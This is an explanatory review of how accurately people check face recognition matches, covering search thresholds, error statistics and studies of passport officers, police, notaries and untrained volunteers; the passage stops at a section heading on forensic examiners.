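# Human review of face recognition matches: accuracy, bias and value as a safeguard

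## How face search works and how its errors are counted

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and scores how alike they are. Police forces use it to identify unknown suspects, passport agencies use it to find people who apply under a second identity, and border authorities use it to check that travelers match their passports. In most of these settings, a person reviews the software's result before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may be an officer with a phone on the street, a facial reviewer who goes through possible matches quickly as part of a wider job, or a facial examiner who specializes in comparing faces in detail for investigations and courts. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a body of American police chiefs, calls this review "arguably the most important" step in a police search. The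 review's value depends on how many of the software's errors reviewers catch and how many errors of their own they add.

### From photograph to candidate list

A search starts with a probe, the image of the unknown person. The software locates the face in the image and passes it through a neural network, a program that has learned from a very large set of labeled photographs which patterns distinguish one person from another. According to Noyes and Hill in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, the network's early layers pick up lines and dots, and later layers combine these into more complex features. The output is a template, a string of numbers that describes the face. To compare two faces, the software measures the angle or distance between their templates and gives a similarity score.

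These scores have no common unit. In *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition algorithms, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores meant a strong match. A score is informative only when compared with the scores that the same algorithm gives to photographs of two different people.

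Merino and colleagues use court documents to reconstruct the whole face search in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020. Surveillance video of a theft yielded three stills with few pixels on the face. The quality assessment was "poor", but the search went ahead. Two algorithms, one from about 2018 and one from 2011, compared the probe with a gallery (the database of known faces) of about 49 million driver's license, state ID and arrest photographs. Each returned a candidate list, which ranked the 243 gallery images with the highest scores. An expired license photograph of Williams was ninth on the newer algorithm's list. His current license photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list, and the older algorithm returned no photograph of him. An image analyst with the Michigan State Police noted several features that the probe and Williams's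 photograph had in common and selected him over the eight images ranked higher, which made him the investigative lead.

### One-to-one and one-to-many

The Detroit search was one-to-many, meaning the software compared one probe with every face in a gallery. One-to-one comparison, or verification, checks only whether two particular images show the same person. For example, an airport e-gate compares the traveler's live image with the photograph on the passport chip. It opens if the two match and otherwise refers the traveler to an officer.

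One-to-many searches also differ from one another, mainly in whether they use a threshold, the similarity score above which the algorithm declares a match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes how operators configure a search for each purpose. The table below lists these configurations, with the e-gate added for comparison.

| Use | Comparison | Threshold | Usual correct result | When a person reviews |
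|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border e-gate | One-to-one | Set to limit impostors | A match | When the gate refers a traveler |
| Watchlist or duplicate license check | One-to-many | High, to limit false alerts | An empty list | After an alert |
| Police investigation | One-to-many | Zero | The right person somewhere on a list of preset length | Always |

### Thresholds and false matches

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the algorithm wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it fails to match. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. In an illustrative system that Noyes and Hill use, the false non-match rate is 13% when the false match rate is 10%, 30% when it is 1%, and 53% when it is 0.1%. That system could not be used in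 an e-gate, because guidelines from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, allow at most 0.1% false matches and 5% false non-matches.

In a one-to-many search the false match rate applies to every face in the gallery, so the chances add up. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula for a search whose subject is not in a gallery of N people:

probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

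When the chance of a false match in a search is small, it is close to the number of people in the gallery (N) times the false match rate. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alerts. With a gallery of a million people and the same threshold, each search has a 63% chance of a false match. Operators of large galleries therefore need far stricter thresholds. For a gallery of 12 million people, NIST calculated that limiting false alerts to 1 search in 400 required a false match rate of about one in 10 billion. These calculations do not fit every product, since a minority of algorithms adjust their scores to keep the false alert rate roughly constant as the gallery grows.

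The false match rate also differs between groups of people. NIST's tests have found higher rates for women, East Asian and African people, and the old and very young, though the gap varies widely by algorithm. Small differences per comparison add up when a search covers a large gallery. Grother imagines a gallery with 20,000 people from a group whose members falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from a group where this happens once in 10 million. A thousand searches from each group would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. If human reviewers caught the same share of errors in both groups, the 25-fold gap would remain.

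### Why an investigative search always returns someone

Police search tools usually have two settings, the number of candidates to return and the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test for the British Home Office, measured the effect of the threshold on searches of a gallery of about 180,000 images. Some searches were for people in the gallery and others were for people who were not. At a threshold of 1000, every search for an absent person returned a candidate. At 1860, a tenth of them did. Between 3052 and 3981 none did, and the algorithm still found everyone who was present. At higher thresholds it missed some of the people who were present, 1% of them at 6040 and 5% at 7727.

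With good photographs, a well-placed threshold can remove the problem. The laboratory's photographs were mostly clear and close to frontal, and it warns that real probes vary in quality and that the threshold may need adjusting to suit them. A blurred or old photograph lowers the true match's score into the range of strangers' scores. In NIST's tests of 2018 algorithms on a gallery of 12 million people, this happened in at least 5% of images. The right person often came first on the list, but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match, so a threshold would have hidden that person from investigators.

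Investigators therefore commonly set the threshold to zero and ask for a fixed number of candidates. The National Physical Laboratory assumed up to 200 candidates for a search on crime footage and up to six when an officer photographs someone in the street. Like a web search engine, the software ranks whatever it has. If the person is not in the gallery, it returns the people who look most like them, so the algorithm's false alarm rate for absent people is 100% by construction. Some tools fall between this design and a search with a set threshold. Grother describes a search in the product of Clearview AI, an American face search company, in which a threshold of 45 returns nothing and the operator can then lower it to 42, which returns two leads. An operator who lowers the threshold after every empty result will in effect always get a list of candidates.

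### The outcomes of a review

When the right person is on the list, selecting them is a hit and selecting nobody is a miss. When the right person is not on the list, selecting nobody is a correct rejection. Selecting the wrong person is a misidentification, whether or not the right person is on the list. The algorithm can also cause a miss before the review begins, by leaving the right person off the list.

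A search without a threshold always returns a candidate, so only the reviewer can prevent a false lead at this stage. If reviewers wrongly pick someone from one in five lists that lack the right person, the algorithm and reviewer together give a false alarm in one in five of those searches, however accurate the algorithm is. Other evidence, such as an alibi, may still clear the person later.

The kind of search determines who a false match harms. The National Physical Laboratory points out that in a search on crime footage, a false match harms someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect despite having been nowhere near the crime. When an officer photographs a person on the street, it harms the person photographed.

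According to NIST, working reviewers can declare an identification or an exclusion (the images show different people), or say that an image has "no value" for comparison. Many experiments leave out this last option. Algorithms cannot properly exclude anyone, because a low score may come from two different faces or from a bad photograph of the same face.

Police records rarely show how often each outcome occurs. Noyes and Hill found few reports on how these systems perform in use, and those often treated the operator's verdict as the truth, so a confident mistake would count as a success. To measure reviewers' errors, researchers need photographs of people whose identities they already know.

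### Sensitivity, criterion and AUC

Many such experiments show people pairs of photographs and ask whether each pair shows one person or two. The simplest score is the percentage correct, but it mixes up two things: how well someone can tell faces apart, and which answer they lean toward when unsure. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates them. It starts from the hit rate, the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same", and the false alarm rate, the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer also calls "same". The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, higher rates give positive values and lower rates give negative ones. Then:

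sensitivity, d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion, c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

A d' of zero means the reviewer cannot tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. A positive criterion means the reviewer leans toward answering "different", and a negative one means the reviewer leans toward "same".

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs:

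| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Reviewer B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.81 | +0.38 |

A and B have the same percentage correct and the same ability, but A would wrongly match three times as many strangers as B and miss a third as many true matches. Their percentages are equal only because half the pairs show the same person and half show different people. If nine pairs in ten showed different people and their error rates stayed the same, A would be right 72% of the time and B 88%.

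Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, applied these measures to 801 untrained people. The false alarm rate was 0.21 on the hardest different-person pairs, which commercial algorithms had scored as very similar, and the hit rate on same-person pairs was 0.67. These rates give a d' of 1.24 and a criterion of 0.18, a mild leaning toward "different". This may come partly from the test, because each person saw nine different-person pairs and only three same-person pairs. The researchers had to pool answers across people because, with so few pairs each, a person could get all three same-person pairs right, and z has no finite value for a hit rate of 1.

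The last common measure, AUC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and it does not depend on where a reviewer draws the line between "same" and "different". Edakoth and colleagues had people rate each pair of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Counting only the most confident "same" ratings as matches gives one hit rate and one false alarm rate, and counting weaker ratings too raises both. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each cutoff. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If the ratings follow two normal curves of equal spread, AUC equals Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z, and reviewers A and B would both have an AUC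 of about 0.90. An algorithm's similarity scores also produce an ROC curve, so researchers can compare people and software on the same scale. AUC does not show whether a reviewer leans towards "same" or "different", so on its own it cannot predict how many false matches the reviewer will let through.

### Three roles for the reviewer

A reviewer's measured accuracy also depends on the task the experiment gave them. In a police search without a threshold, the software proposes candidates and the reviewer alone decides whether any of them is right. Noyes and Hill report that Davies, Innes and Dawson, who evaluated the South Wales Police system in 2018, called it "assisted" rather than "automated" face recognition to make the reviewer's role clear.

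At an e-gate or after a watchlist alert, the reviewer is a supervisor who may override the match or non-match that the algorithm has already declared. How much a supervisor can correct depends on which cases come up for review. An e-gate refers travelers it failed to match, so the officer can clear a genuine traveler or confirm the non-match, but an impostor whom the algorithm wrongly accepts gets through unless the staff monitoring the gates notice.

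The reviewer can also rate the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer. A fixed rule, such as averaging, then combines the reviewer's rating with the algorithm's, which is called fusion. Fusion does well in experiments, but Merino and colleagues found no evidence that agencies use it.

Results from one role do not automatically apply to another. Edakoth and colleagues wanted to know how well people supervise algorithms, but they did not tell their reviewers what the algorithms had decided, to avoid swaying them. Their figures therefore measure how well untrained people spot an algorithm's false matches without knowing its decision, and may not hold for an officer who has already seen the word "match" on the screen.

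## Why people are poor at matching photographs of strangers

Most people easily recognize friends and relatives, even in poor light or from an unusual angle. David White, a psychologist quoted in UNSW Sydney's *Face off for best ID checkers* (2021), calls this a skill that most of us take for granted. Reviewing a face search requires a different skill, unfamiliar face matching, which means deciding whether two images of strangers show the same person. People make far more errors at this, but they don't notice the difference because they recognize friends so well.

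*Variability in photos of the same face* (Jenkins, White and colleagues, 2011) suggests two reasons why people fail to notice how much photos of one person vary. First, people link very different images of a friend to one person so readily that they don't see the differences between the images. Second, people rarely discover their errors with strangers. Someone who passes the same stranger on two days and fails to recognize them the second time assumes they were two different people.

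### How much one face varies

A person's face changes with expression and age, and lighting and the camera affect how it looks in a photograph. As a result, two photographs of one person can look less alike than photographs of two different people.

Jenkins and colleagues tested how people cope with this variation. They downloaded 20 photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities, shuffled them and asked 20 British students, who knew neither woman, to sort them by person into as many groups as they liked. The students made between 3 and 16 groups, with a median of 7.5, and none made the correct two. Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew both women sorted the same photographs almost perfectly. The photographs therefore held enough information to sort them correctly, but only people who knew the women could use it.

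Nearly all the students' errors came from treating photographs of one woman as photographs of several people. In a face search, this kind of error leads to a missed match. On average, each student mistook one woman for the other less than once. The experiment is weaker evidence about misidentifications, because it involved only two women and not the close lookalikes that a search returns.

The sorting task is easy when people know how many identities the photographs show. Bindemann and Hole (2020), in *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*, describe an experiment in which people who knew in advance that there were two identities made almost no errors. Andrews and Burton (2013), in *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, found that people who had this information while sorting also did better on a later matching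 test. A reviewer cannot have this information, because they have to decide whether the images show one person or two.

Familiarity helps because each face varies in its own way. Someone who has seen a friend tired, laughing and badly lit has learned which differences between images to ignore for that friend. One theory is that people store something like an average of all the images they have seen of a person, in which the effects of light and expression cancel out. In another experiment that Bindemann and Hole review, people had to find a target among 30 faces. They succeeded about 50% of the time with one photograph of the target and about 90% of the time with six. The improvement did not carry over to other faces, so learning how one person's appearance varies does little to help a reviewer match photographs of someone else.

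Reviewers usually have only one or two photographs of each person, and some photographs are poor likenesses. Jenkins and colleagues asked 20 students to rate 480 photographs of British celebrities from 1 (an extremely poor likeness) to 7 (extremely good). Open-mouthed smiles scored higher than neutral expressions. Photographs that met passport rules averaged 3.92, compared with 4.23 for those that did not. The difference is small, but it suggests that the standard pose, which makes photographs easier to compare, does not make them better likenesses.

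### Errors with good photographs

People also make many errors when the photographs vary very little. In *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999) showed people a picture of a young man from high-quality video above ten photographs of possible matches. He was among the ten in half of the trials. The pictures differed only in the camera used. They were taken on the same day, in good light and a very similar pose, and viewers had unlimited time (Burton, White and McNeill, 2010, *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*). Viewers were right 70% of the time whether or not the man was among the ten, so when he was absent they chose the wrong man in about 30% of trials.

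Accuracy rose only to 80% in a follow-up study in which the target was always present. Bruce and colleagues also let viewers replay short video clips of the target as often as they needed, but this helped only slightly. In their last experiment, viewers relied mostly on external features, such as hair and the outline of the head. Hair is a poor guide to identity because people can change it and strangers can have similar hair.

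Burton and colleagues built the Glasgow Face Matching Test (GFMT) to measure the same ability with pairs of faces. They photographed 304 volunteers with two cameras about 15 minutes apart and made 168 pairs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. For the different-person pairs, they chose the faces that people in a pilot study had judged most similar. The 300 people who took the test averaged 89.9% correct. They wrongly accepted 12% of different-person pairs and wrongly rejected 8% of same-person pairs. A new group of 194 people averaged 81.3% on a short version with the 40 hardest pairs.

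The newer GFMT2 includes some of the variation that the original test left out, with pairs that differ in expression, head angle and the distance between camera and face. *Face matching and metacognition* reports an average accuracy of 74.5% on one of the GFMT2's 40-pair forms. Guessing would give 50% on all of these tests.

### Age, pose, ethnicity and image quality

Passports are commonly valid for ten years, so an officer may have to match a traveler to a photograph that is almost ten years old. The Kent Face Matching Test uses a much shorter gap. Each pair has a passport-style photograph and a student ID photograph, taken 8.8 months apart on average. Merino and colleagues report that 60 untrained people averaged 66% on the 40-pair version. They also describe a test by Phillips and colleagues that paired indoor with outdoor photographs, on which 31 untrained people had a median of 68%.

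| Test | Main differences between the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GFMT, all 168 pairs | Camera | 89.9% |
| GFMT, 40 hardest pairs | Camera | 81.3% |
| GFMT2, 40-pair form | Expression, head angle, camera distance | 74.5% |
| Indoor and outdoor pairs | Lighting, expression, appearance | 68% (median) |
| Kent test, 40 pairs | Months of age, pose, lighting, expression | 66% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of any one factor. The Kent photographs differ in several ways at once, and the researchers picked similar-looking people for the different-person pairs. Phillips and colleagues chose pairs that an algorithm had found difficult. Bruce and colleagues, however, varied viewpoint and expression within one experiment, and accuracy fell when either differed between the target and the ten photographs.

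People also tend to recognize faces of their own ethnicity better than those of other groups, a tendency psychologists call the other-race effect. Its size in difficult matching tasks is less certain. Merino and colleagues cite a test by Jeckeln and colleagues in which 105 people, about half of them Black and half white, judged difficult pairs of Black and white faces. Median accuracy was between 56% and 64% for both groups of viewers. Scores this close to chance make a difference between groups hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence against the effect. Poor footage may also make some faces harder to match than others. In an experiment by Keval and Sasse, people who viewed heavily compressed security video said the eyes, nose and mouth were hard to make out, particularly on darker-skinned faces.

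To measure the effect of resolution, Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of police photographs. Each pair had one sharp image and one reduced until the pupils were only 30 to 5 pixels apart. Guidance for face recognition software suggests 64 to 128 pixels. Viewers had 15 seconds to answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". The researchers scored certainty as 1 for "yes" or "no", 0.5 for either "probably" answer and 0 for "unsure".

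| Pixels between the pupils | Correct | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% |

The last accuracy figure is below 50% probably because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. Even the 30-pixel score is low, partly because the researchers had selected pairs that were hard for their algorithm. It is more worrying for human review that people's certainty barely changed between 30 and 10 pixels while their accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points. At 10 pixels the algorithm still classified 95.3% of the pairs correctly. A person checking its answers on such images would have had little basis for overruling it, but might well have felt confident enough to do so. At 5 pixels the algorithm failed too, classifying only 26.6% of the pairs correctly.

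### Time pressure and long sessions

Border officers work under time pressure. In Britain, the target has been to process 95% of European passengers within 25 minutes of joining the queue. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, imitated this with a progress bar for the queue and a dial showing whether the viewer was on schedule. Viewers could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time later. With good photographs, time pressure had little effect on accuracy until it became extreme. Students who had an average of four or two seconds per pair were right about 85% of the time, and those who had one second were right 75.5% of the time.

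In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) repeated the experiment with harder material. They paired new portraits with student ID photographs at least three months old, and only 15 of the 200 pairs showed different people. Cutting the average time per pair from ten seconds to four raised the error rate by about 7 percentage points. In a second experiment, cutting it from eight seconds to four made students 11 percentage points worse at spotting pairs that showed different people.

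Time spent on the task did more harm than time pressure. In the first experiment, the 80 students worked through five blocks of 40 pairs. Between the first block and the last, their accuracy on different-person pairs fell from 74% to 53%, while their accuracy on same-person pairs rose from 66% to 81%. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, did not change reliably, but they became increasingly inclined to answer "same". At a border, that tendency would speed up genuine travelers but let more impostors through.

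The students knew that different-person pairs would be in the minority, which may have encouraged the drift. But Bindemann and colleagues had found a similar shift when half the pairs showed different people. According to Fysh and Bindemann, earlier experiments found that regular rest breaks did not prevent the drift, and its cause is unclear. It also starts early in a task. At roughly three seconds per pair, with a one-second pause between pairs, the students worked for less than 15 minutes, whereas a border officer's shift lasts hours.

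### Differences between people

People vary widely in how well they match faces. Scores ranged from 62% to 100% on the full GFMT, and from 51%, which is close to chance, to 100% on the short version. The weakest quarter of people made at least 24 errors on the full test's 168 pairs. Neither age nor sex predicted the scores.

These differences are fairly stable. UNSW Sydney and the University of York, which developed the GFMT2, report a correlation of 0.774 between people's scores when they took its 80-pair version twice, a week apart. This means the first score accounts for about 60% of the variation in the second. One test therefore gives useful but imperfect information about a person. Results also depend on the choice of test. *Investigating the stability of individual differences* (2025) compared two face recognition tasks with the same structure and similar images. About one person in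 six scored more than a standard deviation higher on one task than on the other, and the best and worst performers were more consistent than those in the middle.

Whether a face test score counts as good depends on the comparison group. In *Normative face recognition ability test scores vary across online participant pools*, Popovic, Dunn and colleagues (2025) gave the GFMT2 and two other face tests to several groups. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored about 10 percentage points lower than university students and people from Prolific, a site that recruits research volunteers. An agency that judged applicants against the Mechanical Turk average would set its standard too low.

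Being good with faces in daily life also doesn't reliably predict skill at matching photographs of strangers. Burton and colleagues found that GFMT scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with memory for unfamiliar faces, but 0.42 with scores on a test of matching line drawings of objects. This fits the idea that people compare strangers' faces much as they compare any two pictures, without the knowledge that makes a friend's face easy to recognize.

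People seem to judge their own matching ability poorly, although much of the evidence is indirect. Fysh and Bindemann cite research in which people based their estimates on how well they recognize faces they know. This may explain why the students in their own study answered in about three seconds when they were allowed eight, though lack of motivation could also explain it. In the resolution experiment, people felt only slightly less certain when they were guessing, which also suggests poor self-judgment. None of these results shows whether strong matchers know that they are better than weak ones. An employer who needs good matchers has reason to test applicants rather than rely on their word.

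### How the tests differ from real work

Matching faces in the laboratory is easier than in real work in several ways. People who take the GFMT compare clear photographs taken on the same day and have nothing else to do. An officer may have to work from an old passport photograph while also checking names and travel documents, with a queue waiting. The test's different-person pairs are also easier in one respect, because Burton and colleagues chose lookalikes from a database of 304 people, while a police search may draw on tens of millions. Having the person present does not make up for these difficulties, since two studies that Burton and colleagues cite found that matching a live face to a photograph was no easier than matching two photographs.

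Other features make the tests harder. Researchers often choose difficult pairs because easy ones would not separate good matchers from poor ones. People taking a test also cannot ask for more photographs or question the traveler, as a working reviewer can. More photographs are likely to help if the reviewer can be sure that they all show the same person. Error rates from the tests also do not apply directly to a border, where most travelers carry their own passports.

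In some of the studies that Fysh and Bindemann cite, passport officers did no better than student volunteers, even though the officers had more experience and more reason to be careful. An officer's mistake could let in an impostor or lead to an arrest, while students have less at stake.

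## How accurate passport officers, police and other identity checkers are

Passport officers, police officers and bank clerks compare strangers' faces far more often than students do. To test whether this practice improves accuracy, researchers have compared people who do this work with people who do not, and long-serving staff with newer colleagues. Most studies have found little or no benefit among staff who check identities as one part of a wider job.

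### Cashiers and photo cards

In one of the earliest tests in a real workplace, *When Seeing Should Not Be Believing* (1997), Kemp, Towell and Pike studied whether supermarket cashiers could check shoppers against photographs on credit cards. According to Times Higher Education, 44 students went shopping with cards that carried genuine signatures and one of four kinds of photograph. The photograph showed the shopper as they currently looked, the shopper with a changed appearance, a different person who looked like the shopper, or a different person who did not.

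The cashiers accepted about half of the fraudulent cards and turned down many genuine ones. According to Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999), in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, cashiers detected 36% of the frauds when the photograph resembled the shopper and 66% when it bore no particular resemblance. The photographs were only two centimeters square, which probably made matching harder. Some cashiers may also have been reluctant to challenge a customer, but that would not explain why they refused many genuine cards. The figures cover only cashiers, so they do not show whether the job had made them better at this than other people.

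### Passport officers in Sydney

Passport officers are a better test of whether experience helps, because they routinely compare faces at work. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. The officers had done the job for more than eight and a half years on average, and some for over 20. All but three had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature.

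In the first test, 34 students posed as applicants and went from desk to desk to be checked by 30 officers. Each student handed over a card with a code number, which the officer typed into a laptop. The laptop showed a photograph of either that student or another one, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether it showed the student in front of them. The students could not see the screen and did not know which cards were fraudulent, so they could not reveal the answer through their behavior.

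The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of the valid ones. The test was easier than their usual work in two ways. The valid photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers chose the best lookalike for each fraudulent photograph from a small, varied group of students of the same sex. A real impostor can search more widely for a passport whose holder looks similar.

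Two years later, 21 of the students supplied a new photograph and a scan of their current passport or driver's license. The researchers paired each new photograph with either the scan or the student's old photograph from the first test, and made different-person pairs in the same way. 27 officers and 38 university students judged 84 pairs with no time limit. Across both groups, participants correctly judged 70.9% of same-person pairs and 89.4% of different-person pairs. The officers took much longer but were not reliably more accurate overall. They did better than the students in one of the four conditions, matching a new photograph to the same person's official ID, where the students did particularly badly. This is close to the officers' usual work, so experience or training may have helped them.

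In the test with recent photographs, the officers mostly erred by accepting impostors, but in the test with older ones, both groups mostly erred by rejecting genuine pairs. White and colleagues suggest that an older photograph looks less like its owner but no more like anyone else. An officer's error rates on recent photographs may therefore be a poor predictor of the mistakes the same officer makes with old ones.

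Thirty officers also took the 40-pair version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test. They averaged 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general public, a difference that could be due to chance.

Officers' years of service did not predict their accuracy on any of the three tests. The correlations were −0.24 for the live test, about zero for the photograph test and −0.11 for the Glasgow test. With about 30 officers, a correlation must be nearly 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance. These results make a large benefit from experience unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

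### Police officers and surveillance video

Police officers often work with worse images than passport officers do. In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, Burton and colleagues tested 20 officers on a police training course, who had an average of 13.5 years' service. The officers watched ten short clips, twice each, of people entering a university building, filmed by a low-cost security camera. They then looked at 20 good photographs and rated, on a seven-point scale, how sure they were that each person had appeared in the clips.

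The officers did no better than 20 students who had never met the people in the clips, and both groups did poorly. The people in the clips were psychology lecturers, and 20 of their own students performed very well on the same footage. In a second experiment, the researchers covered parts of the picture and asked students to name lecturers they knew. Hiding the body or disrupting the gait made little difference, but hiding the head made recognition much harder, so the students mainly recognized faces. An officer who has met a suspect may therefore recognize them in footage that is of little use to an officer who has not.

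This is weaker evidence about officers who review face searches, because the sample was small and the officers tested had to remember the faces, whereas a reviewer can look at both images side by side. Memory for strangers' faces is only loosely related to skill at matching them.

### Notaries, bank staff and security staff

Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, tested a much larger group, mostly notaries. American states appoint notaries to witness the signing of important documents, and they must check signers' identities. The notaries, along with bank employees and students, looked at 30 pairs of photographs online, with no time limit, and judged whether each pair showed the same person. Each pair had a student ID photograph set into a mock driver's license and a second photograph. Half the pairs showed different people. In the rest, the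 second photograph was on average a year and a half newer.

| Group | People | Average age | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35 | 21 | 1.87 | −0.01 |
| Bank employees | 67 | 39 | 1.77 | −0.17 |
| Notaries | 848 | 50 | 1.70 | −0.25 |

(Negative criterion values mean a leaning toward "same". Papesh scored the test the other way round, so the signs here are reversed.)

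A reviewer with a d' of 1.70 and no bias toward answering "match" or "mismatch" would be right about 80% of the time. After adjusting for age, Papesh found that the sensitivity results were about 12 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. Years in the job and the number of IDs checked each week did not predict accuracy either.

Age complicates any study of experience, because long-serving staff tend to be older. In Papesh's data, older people were slightly less accurate, with correlations of about −0.13. Age explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, but it could still hide a small benefit from experience. Papesh therefore ran a separate comparison of professionals aged 30 to 50. Those who checked more than ten IDs a week did no better than those who checked fewer or those who checked none.

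Only 39 people in that age band checked more than ten IDs a week, so the study is better evidence about occasional checking than about constant practice. Passport staff get far more practice, yet in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, officers who checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day were no more accurate on such lists than untrained students.

Professional ID screeners matched faces no better than other people in three experiments reported in *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021), whatever their type of security job or previous training. The first experiment included only 24 professionals, who were on average 11 years older than the comparison group, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

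### Evidence that some staff do better

Some studies have found that practice makes a difference. Weatherford and colleagues describe an experiment by Towler and colleagues with 204 participants, in which passport officers outperformed novices at matching photographs. Their advantage grew modestly as the task became harder. This fits the Sydney result, in which officers did better than students only with the official ID photographs.

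Wirth and Carbon (2017), in *An easy game for frauds?*, also studied how professional experience affects passport matching, but later researchers cite their study in opposite ways. Weatherford and colleagues list it among studies in which experience did not help, while others cite it as a contrast to the Sydney findings.

The review *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* counted 29 published comparisons of professionals and novices, 12 of which found no significant difference. The count includes specialists, who consistently do better than novices, so it does not show how likely an ordinary officer is to outperform a student. The 12 null results also do not prove that the groups were equal, since small studies often miss small differences. The evidence suggests that ordinary checkers are at best modestly better than untrained people, and that employers cannot assume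 they are better at all.

### Why practice may not teach

People improve most reliably with practice when they find out whether they were right. White and colleagues point out that passport officers rarely do. Genuine applicants and impostors both leave without complaint when they are accepted, so the officer can't tell whether the decision was correct. Records may not help later, because many impostors are never caught. Fysh and Bindemann note that the true scale of the problem at the British border is unknown.

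Papesh describes a notary who failed to spot an impostor. In 2008 a group of con artists murdered a California art dealer, and one of them posed as him to sign over control of his bank account. The notary checked the impostor's ID and approved the transfer. The group later returned to the same notary and signed over more of the dealer's property. A fingerprint in the notary's records eventually helped convict them, but nothing at the first meeting had alerted the notary to the error.

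Officers are more likely to find out when they wrongly reject someone, because a genuine traveler will usually object and can produce other documents. Suppose an officer checks 1,000 people a week, one of whom is an impostor, and makes errors at the rates in the Sydney live test. The officer would miss an impostor about once every seven weeks and probably never hear about it, but would wrongly challenge about 60 genuine people every week. Almost all the feedback would therefore suggest that the officer was too suspicious.

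Such one-sided experience might make staff too willing to accept a poor likeness. Papesh similarly suggested that seeing so many valid IDs may teach checkers to tolerate large differences between a face and its photograph. The notaries were more inclined than the students to answer "same", but the difference was too uncertain to support the idea.

White and colleagues also suggest that staff may not know how hard it is to match strangers' faces, and so may not realize they have anything to learn. *When experience does not lead to expertise*, a Psychonomic Society commentary on Papesh's study, stresses instead that the notaries and bank staff had plenty of experience but no training in face matching. But lack of training cannot be the whole explanation, since nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a course. The missing-feedback explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it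 by varying the feedback staff received at work.

Another possibility is that genes influence people's ability to match unfamiliar faces and training does little to change it, as Young and Burton (2018) argue in *Are we face experts*. If so, the accuracy of a workforce depends mainly on whom the employer hires. The Sydney office does not appear to have hired people who were unusually good at matching faces. Its officers' average Glasgow score was no higher than the general population's, and the standard deviation was the same, at 10.4 percentage points. Some officers scored 100% on the study's tests, while others scored below 70%.

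White and colleagues therefore recommend aptitude tests for recruits. Their data give this some support, because officers with higher Glasgow scores were better at spotting impostors in the live test, though the correlation was only 0.43. Glasgow scores did not predict how often officers accepted valid photographs, probably because nearly all the officers did well at this.

### Ordinary staff and specialist units

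Facial examiners and police super-recognizers are the groups that consistently outperform untrained people. Their work differs from that of ordinary checkers in several ways. *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* lists selection, mentoring, deliberate practice, motivation, feedback and training as possible reasons for their success, and says researchers have yet to work out how much each contributes.

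Face comparison experts also did better than border guards at detecting morphs, which are images blended from two faces. In the University of Reading's *Man vs Machine*, experts averaged 72.6% accuracy and border guards 64.7% when they could compare the suspect image with a trusted one.

A job title such as "police officer" is therefore a poor guide to how well someone matches faces. The same force may employ an officer who checks a search result on a phone and a facial examiner who prepares evidence for court, but the examiner's test results are not evidence of the officer's accuracy.

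## Forensic facial examiners: methods and measured accuracy

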